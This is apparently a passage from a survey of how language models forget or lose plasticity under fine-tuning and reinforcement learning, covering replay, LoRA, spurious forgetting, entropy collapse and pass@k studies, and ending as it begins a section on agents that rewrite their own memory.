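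Replay can't help much if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two models with 6 million weights, one pretrained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. The researchers also found that among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites 2023 work in which forgetting instead increased as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Larger models usually start with stronger skills, so they may have had more to lose.

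### Restricting the update

Another approach is to restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each chosen weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. This saves memory and limits the directions in which the model can change, but not how far it can move in those directions.

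LoRA may offer little protection against forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method. LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the test may understate how much it can learn, but the low rate would not obviously explain why it forgot more.

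*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes limiting changes in the model's outputs instead, by keeping each update close to a reference that moves along with the model. This allows the model to learn things that require a large change, which a fixed reference can prevent. However, many small steps can still take the model far from where it started.

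### A model with 120 billion weights

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer terminal. The training used rank-16 LoRA, and about 22% of the examples were replay. Some of these came from Nemotron's original training data, and the model generated the rest.

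The model's score rose from 56.0% to 61.25% on a Welsh general-knowledge test and from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks. Its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, barely changed, going from 93.6% to 94.0%. So a large model can learn several new things without a visible loss in mathematics, but the experiment included no 120-billion-weight version without replay or LoRA, so it is unclear which of them helped.

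Drayson's trials on a related model with 4 billion weights suggest that replay does not protect every skill equally. The instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without self-generated replay, but was 88.2% with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay, and was 81.1% with it. Other training settings also changed between these trials, so the differences can't be attributed to replay alone. For the final model, Drayson added original training data and more examples of instruction following, and it followed instructions at least as well as Nemotron had.

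## Whether a fine-tuned model's missing skills are still there

In Drayson's trials on a small language model, fine-tuning cut the mathematics score by more than four points. The score alone doesn't show why the model gives fewer right answers. The weights that did the mathematics may have changed beyond repair, or they may be intact while another part of the network keeps their results from reaching the output. Measuring how quickly the model relearns the skill can help distinguish between these explanations.

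Psychologists have long distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what they can currently recall. Similarly, some of the skills that language models seem to lose are still stored. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt was enough to bring lost capabilities back.

### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of small models trained on artificial tasks, so that they knew exactly which skills each model had started with. One model learned to count the a's, b's or c's in a string, depending on the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b's.

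Some versions of the fine-tuning data also included a deliberate shortcut. Most or all of the strings in them contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. A model that had rarely counted b's during pretraining tended to learn this shortcut, and its accuracy at counting a's soon collapsed.

When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 units from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, it could count a's again and became worse at counting b's. They had picked the units whose removal most improved counting a's, but choosing so few units adds too little information to rebuild the skill, so most of the machinery for counting a's must have survived fine-tuning. They call the deleted part a "wrapper", a small addition that changes what the network does with an old skill. It resembles the mutations in Canino-Koning's digital organisms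 that disabled code without removing it.

They also trained a probe, a linear formula, to read the number of a's from the network's internal activity. In most cases the probe worked about as well as it did on the original model. It did worse on models that had learned the shortcut at the higher of two learning rates, so larger training steps probably do more lasting damage.

Finally, they retrained the models to count a's. The control was a model that had learned to count b's but not a's.

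| Model | Steps to regain or learn counting a's | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Often counted b's in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Rarely counted b's in pretraining | About 3,000 | About 0.33 |
| Control | About 4,500 | |

The control could already count one letter, so these figures probably understate how much less training the fine-tuned models needed than an untrained network would. The control also reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, while the fine-tuned models began to recover even at the lower one.

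A test with more natural text gave weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues took models that could write short children's stories with a plot twist and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56% for the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate used to remove the twists, and 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control matched them. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, so the early gap could be chance. The loss during retraining is more convincing, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell in the fine-tuned models to a level that the controls never reached.

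### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a fall in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge remains intact. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about people from this group, and later about 20,000 new people. Because all the people were invented, facts about the new ones could not help the model answer questions about the old ones.

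Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions, in a single pass, and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%, up from 11% before retraining. The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. Retraining recovered about 85 of the 89 percentage points lost by the end of training, so only about 4 came from answers the model no longer had.

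The savings formula does not quite fit this experiment, because a fresh learner could never reach 96% by studying the other half of the questions. Savings on the facts themselves were therefore close to 1.

Zheng and colleagues explain the result by treating performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as learning the old questions had, and infer that these steps undid the old task alignment. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without any old data, while mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

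The account fits the recovery, but it is imprecise. Task alignment is in effect whatever part of performance isn't explained by knowledge, and it is not obvious why alignment should break down when the old and new questions have the same format.

The recovery experiment used questions from the old task. In another experiment, unrelated training also restored some old performance. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row. The table shows its test scores in percent on four of them, and omits the rows for two tasks that came between finance and science.

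| Latest training task | Detecting opinions | Finance | Science | First arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting opinions | 56.6 | | | |
| Finance | 37.9 | 71.3 | | |
| Science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.3 | |
| First arithmetic task | 41.8 | 62.4 | 24.5 | 65.3 |
| Second arithmetic task | 43.3 | 66.6 | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Simplifying text | 45.9 | 56.4 | 23.9 | 27.2 |

After the science task, the model scored zero on detecting opinions and on finance. Both tasks require choosing one of a few labels, so guessing would have scored higher. The model was probably answering in the wrong form. Five passes through roughly 5,000 arithmetic problems then brought the finance score back to 88% of its original level. The model was scored only at the end of each task, so the recovery may have needed far fewer problems.

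The science and arithmetic scores fell and stayed low. Freezing the bottom six layers throughout kept the first arithmetic task at 70% instead of 27%, but it did not help with science, which ended at 23.92% in ordinary training and with the bottom three or six layers frozen. The identical scores suggest that all three models may have been giving the same answer to every question. If so, the low score is a poor measure of how much science they still knew, and brief retraining on a few science questions would show whether the knowledge had survived.

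### Old facts that return without practice

Palit and colleagues identified a more specific way that fine-tuning can hide knowledge. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details came from separate lists, so the two groups lived in different cities, for example. They then taught the model about new people whose details all came from B's lists.

Recall of the facts about A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though training continued on the new facts alone, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

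A much simpler network behaves the same way. It receives each fact's subject as a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts have in common. Early in fine-tuning, almost every new fact pushes the network toward B's answers. Because all the facts share $\mu$, this push moves the internal representation $h$ of every fact, including those about A, at a rate of roughly

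$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts.

The network then rescales every representation to a standard length, as ordinary language models do. Suppose the part identifying a fact has length 1, and the shared shift reaches length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is then $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so rescaling shrinks the identifying part to about a third of its former size. The representations of facts about A still differ from one another in the same ways, but the network now favors B's answers for all of them.

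The shift helps at first because it moves the new facts toward the right list. Once the network has learned each new fact, the shift obscures those details too, so training reverses it and A's facts come back. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the larger model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

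They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights trained on real text. They taught it new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. This recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities, countries and languages, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it.

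Even then, most of the old facts had survived. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix, the model could recall most of them again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had at the same accuracy on new facts.

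This is the best evidence that forgetting can be partly hidden and partly real, because a specific intervention separates the two. But the experiments tested recall of facts, not skills such as translation or reasoning, and included only one model trained on real text. The two kinds of new facts also differed in ways other than how predictable their answers were.

### Longer pretraining makes models easier to damage

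How much fine-tuning harms a model also seems to depend on how long the model was pretrained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier model of similar size, saved at different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later versions were better. After fine-tuning on conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The same tests showed no such reversal in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

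To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Past a certain point, the harm from this added fragility outweighed the gains from extra pretraining.

Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. A simple network learns patterns from its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$ reduces the network's error, but it also gives the noise something else to damage. The resulting change in error, measured after adding the noise, is at least

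$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, each additional one leaves the network worse off after the noise.

Tuning the learning rate does not always prevent this damage. In tests on a model with 30 million weights, Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six new tasks. Very long pretraining still worsened results on two of the tasks, and in four cases the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

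The length of pretraining is probably not the only cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that forgetting in the model SmolLM jumped exactly when this happened. The loss also became sharper then, meaning it rose more steeply when the weights changed. The OLMo-1B comparison did not separate the two causes, because its later versions also had lower learning rates. But Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and fragility still grew with the amount of training.

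Changes to pretraining can make a model forget less when it is later fine-tuned. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in models with 60 million weights, an optimizer that avoids sharp solutions delayed the point at which further pretraining became harmful. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also let models learn a new task with less forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. The model with the best pretraining loss is therefore not always the best one to fine-tune, just as Lillo and Cheney's best policy for an old task was not always the best starting point for a new one.

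These studies show that fine-tuning disturbs some models more than others, but they don't show how much of the loss is permanent. Springer and colleagues measured performance after fine-tuning, not how quickly the old abilities would return. Some of the lost ability may still be present, since Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate deepened the reversible collapse.

### Learning a ninth language

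*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* reports the most direct test of plasticity in language models. Researchers at the AI company Zyphra trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens per language each turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so each test began with a model that had never trained on Vietnamese.

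At first, training on other languages made the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The effects were small. The 314-million-weight model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by a little over 1.5%, then began to rise again.

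The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline began:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.827}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token turns. Doubling a model's size postpones the decline by only about 77%. The formula predicts that the decline begins at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, would already be past the start of its decline. But these predictions extend to models more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula did not closely fit all eight sizes tested.

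Three of the smaller models also began to learn Vietnamese more slowly when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause of the slowdown. Optimizer averages left over from earlier languages did not cause it in the rotation experiment, because the researchers reset the optimizer at the start of each language.

No single internal measure explained the loss of plasticity. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Average weight size did not reliably track the loss either.

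Like the OLMo-1B comparison, this experiment measured a model against an earlier version of itself. A model that learns Vietnamese 1% less efficiently than it did at its best probably still has a great deal of knowledge about language that an untrained network lacks. The results therefore show a decline in plasticity, but not the negative savings of Abbas's Atari agents, which relearned games more slowly than they had first learned them.

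### Telling dormant, erased and trapped skills apart

A developer could test whether a missing skill is still there by comparing the fine-tuned model with a similar one that never had the skill. The developer would train both models on the old skill and, separately, on an unrelated skill new to both.

| State of the old skill | Time to regain it, compared with the control | Time to learn the unrelated skill, compared with the control |
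|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Much shorter | About the same |
| Erased | About the same | About the same |
| Trapped | Longer, or never regained | Usually also longer |

The second comparison checks for a general slowdown in learning, which can make a partly preserved skill look erased. A trapped model might also learn unrelated skills normally. This could happen in reinforcement learning if the model no longer tries the answers that would earn a reward for the old skill.

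The choice of retraining material also matters. Zheng and colleagues could retrain on one half of the questions and test on the other because one invented person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. But a model retrained on half of a set of arithmetic problems could learn the method afresh and apply it to the rest. For general skills like this, a high score after retraining doesn't by itself show that the skill survived, so the developer also needs to know how long the control took to learn it.

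Deleting or subtracting part of the fine-tuning, as Jain et al. and Palit et al. did, can reveal a dormant skill without retraining. Failing to reveal a skill this way is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because it may survive in a form that the edit does not uncover. Fine-tuning is most likely to erase a skill in a model with little spare capacity, like the one that Marek et al. pretrained almost to saturation.

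## Reinforcement learning that narrows what a language model tries

A fine-tuned model can fail to regain an old skill even though it learns other things normally. Reinforcement learning can make rewarded answers so common that the model almost never gives any others, and then it can't discover when another answer would do better. The failure comes from too little search rather than damage to the network. Researchers have studied it mostly in models trained on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check each answer.

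They rely on two measurements. Policy entropy is the spread of a model's choices. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if it is evenly split between two tokens. Researchers average it over all the positions in the model's answers.

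Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

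### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

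They also followed a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its scores in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

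Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, by which point pass@256 had barely fallen. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16 points in the same period, so some of the late narrowing may be overfitting to a small training set.

A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Success by luck is even less likely in programming, where the code had to pass a set of tests.

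The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On a competition with 30 problems, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19, all among the 23 that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not give them new reasoning abilities. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts.

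Low entropy explained only part of the narrowing. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, until its entropy matched the base model's, slightly improved its results with many attempts, but it still did worse than the base model.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the trained model's lead over its base model disappeared with many attempts. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The trained model's answers were also much less varied, with an average of 3.2 different openings among 16 answers to the same problem, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

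Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered roughly 90% of the gain in pass@1. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had therefore taught the model some useful choices, which could be used without losing as much variety.

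### How entropy collapses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and did nothing to preserve their entropy. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept declining toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and leveled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. They fitted the relation between the two with

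$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is accuracy on problems held back from training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy by $0.54a$, but the remaining 0.1 is worth only another $0.11a$. When they fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

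The fit does not show that falling entropy causes the gain in accuracy, or that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, so a curve with two adjustable constants could link them even if something else drives both. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives a counterexample in which one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the model scored 71% on a mathematics test. The best method in the comparison scored 77.2%, but the methods' entropy ranking did not predict their accuracy ranking.

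The explanation for why entropy falls is on firmer ground. For a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, Cui and colleagues prove that one small training step changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(y),\; \pi(y)\,A(y)\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $A(y)$ its advantage and $\eta$ the size of the step. Entropy falls when the answers that earn the most reward are already likely, and rises when they are rare. A pretrained model's likely answers are often right, so reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing preferences. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, and it was larger for easier problems.

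*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse in entropy. The diversity of the training data and the use of answers from earlier versions of the model also affected entropy.

### A choice between two answers

A model with two possible answers, A and B, shows how a strong preference can become a trap. It begins by giving each answer half the time. At first only A earns a reward of 1, and later only B does.

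Suppose training uses exact gradients, which average over every possible answer instead of a sample. If $p$ is the probability of B, then once B earns the reward, each step changes the log-odds of B by

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\eta\,p(1-p)$$

While A earns the reward, the change has the same size and the opposite sign. The expression stays the same if we swap $p$ and $1-p$, so losing a preference takes as long as acquiring it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the model needs about 5,000 steps to go from giving A half the time to giving it 99.9% of the time, and about 5,000 more to return to giving it half the time after the reward changes.

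The specialist then needs another 5,000 steps to reach 99.9% for B. A fresh model would need only those 5,000 steps, so the specialist takes twice as long and its savings are −1. It still makes steady progress.

With sampling, progress depends on whether B appears at all. If B has a probability of 0.001, the chance that a group of eight answers contains it is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

In the remaining groups, all eight answers are A and earn nothing, so GRPO has no training signal. When the model was first learning to prefer A, over 99% of groups contained both answers.

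When B does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. One success among eight answers gets an advantage of about 2.6, because GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation. Averaged over many groups, GRPO moves the model toward B more than twice as fast as exact gradients would at this point. But a training run may use a question only a few times, and the chance of seeing B even once in ten groups is less than 8%. If B's probability were one in a million, the model would need 125,000 groups on average to produce it once.

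Training with exact gradients can also favor a worse choice at first when there are more than two choices. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which the best choice starts with a probability of 1%, the second best with 5% and the worst with 94%. Training first moves the model toward the second-best choice. If the best choice instead starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, the model approaches the best choice quickly.

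Unlike a network that has lost plasticity, which would learn slowly even from correct examples, a network in this trap can still learn quickly from them. If a trainer showed the model answer B, a supervised step would change the log-odds by $2\eta(1-p)$, a thousand times as much as an exact-gradient reinforcement-learning step when $p = 0.001$. About 40 such supervised steps would raise B's probability to one half.

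The model's performance on B has fallen, which counts as forgetting, but its weights may still hold everything needed to produce B, so the trap also differs from erasing a skill. A model could also be trapped without having forgotten anything, if it had never preferred B. Replaying old examples of B would help by showing the model the missing answer. Replacing inactive units would help only if it made the model try B more often.

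### Keeping other answers available

Cui and colleagues tried to counter this narrowing by adding a reward for high entropy. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but didn't make the model more accurate than the alternatives.

Another approach, called clip-higher, raises a limit in GRPO that is meant to prevent large jumps in a token's probability. GRPO stops rewarding an increase beyond a set ratio, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 before the next batch of answers, but one at 0.001 can reach only 0.0012. A higher limit lets the probability of rare but successful tokens rise further.

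Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates from the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. At the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method ignores a small random selection of the high-covariance tokens during an update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics tests.

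| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These gains suggest that the models, especially the larger one, could learn more than they did with ordinary GRPO. But the scores measure typical accuracy, not whether the models could solve more problems with many attempts.

Preserving entropy does not guarantee that a model can recover from failure. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model with 7 billion weights trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on a mathematics test at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly all its answers then failed, most updates received no useful signal, and accuracy stayed near zero. This resembles the two-choice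 trap, except that the model had moved away from a behavior that was earning rewards.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give more weight to successes to which the model had assigned low probability. For simple choices with exact gradients, they prove that a limiting version of this method can escape a bad preference in a time that grows with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. In the two-choice example, where that ratio is 999 to 1, ordinary training takes a time roughly proportional to the ratio itself. When the method learns from samples, the better answer still has to appear among them.

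#### Longer training with resets

Some researchers argue that most experiments stop too early. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs.

They combined clip-higher with more random sampling and a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. More random sampling alone only delayed the collapse. As the model improved, the drift penalty increasingly held it back, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's running averages. Unlike the resets used against lost plasticity, this left the model's weights unchanged. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming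 problems dropped sharply. A reset restored stable training and allowed further gains.

The final model beat its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, because the starting model had failed even easy puzzles by formatting its answers incorrectly. The team reports average scores, not pass@k at large $k$, so these results show that training can remain productive for longer, but not that it gave the model new abilities. The starting model had also learned from a much stronger model's solutions before this training began.

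*ProRL* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on training models to write formal descriptions of what programs should do, the reported expansion was greatest where the starting model was weak.

The evidence on drift penalties is mixed. Cui and colleagues found that a penalty stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Both teams worked with base models, while NVIDIA used a model that could already write coherent solutions and updated its reference model during training. Either difference might explain why the penalty helped in NVIDIA's case.

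#### Showing the model a few answers

Many training systems discard questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since neither kind produces a training signal. This saves computation but removes the hardest questions from training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses these hardest questions to decide where the model needs help.

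In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem and picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all. They gave it a teacher model's solutions to those problems, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The small amount of teaching suggests that the models could still learn and mainly lacked successful examples. However, the gain came from teaching and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find such solutions unaided. An archive of varied solutions, like those used for evolved robots, could in principle supply examples too.

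### Whether training adds new abilities

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so a claim that a model can't solve a problem only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can create an ability in this practical sense. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of attempts. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues treat 0.24% as effectively zero, but a model given 128 attempts would still have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once. The argument is stronger for longer problems, because with ten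 steps the success rate rises from about one attempt in 170,000 to one in 35.

To test the idea, they trained models with GRPO on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. They also found that some skills could get worse during training even as the average reward rose. Reinforcement learning can therefore enable a model to solve long problems while making it worse at solving others.

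The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised training on correct solutions to the same questions came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly. The researchers suggest that the supervised training had already supplied the solutions that reinforcement learning would otherwise have had to discover.

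*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, describes a similar split by size. In models with 3.7 billion weights or more, training raised pass@1 in mathematics by 3 to 17 points and pass@16 by at most 7. In the smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, pass@16 rose by 44 points. These scores come from the training problems, and 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the small model could occasionally solve many of them before training.

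The strongest recent evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves comes from *AuXSpec*, because it uses many attempts and a larger model. Its starting model had 27 billion weights and had already had supervised training on the task. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 85.7% of the problems and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model did with 256. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

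Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes teach a model to solve problems that its starting model can't solve in a few hundred attempts. But narrowing is still common when a capable base model trains on standard mathematics problems, as Zhang and colleagues found in October 2026. It is still unclear to what extent longer training, harder problems and better exploration can shift current models from narrowing towards solving new problems. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't establish a limit for the largest commercial models. Testing for one would require access to versions of those models from before and after reinforcement learning.

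## Agents that rewrite their own memory and instructions

The language models discussed so far changed because a developer trained them. An agent built on a language model can also change while it is in use, by saving notes about its own work and reading them later. After a task, the model writes down a lesson or a reusable procedure, which researchers often call a skill. When a new task $x$ arrives, the agent finds the relevant notes $M(x)$ and adds them to the prompt, so its answer is

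$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\, M(x)])$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same, and the agent stores everything it learns in its notes $M$. Some agents also edit their own instructions, write software tools for later use or retrain their own weights.

These agents mostly keep whatever helped them complete tasks. If an agent fixes software all day and never gets a harmful request, it will accumulate notes on how to get work done but none on when to refuse. Its ability to refuse then goes unrewarded, as does the ability to use maltose in microbes grown only on glucose.

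### Four ways an agent can update itself

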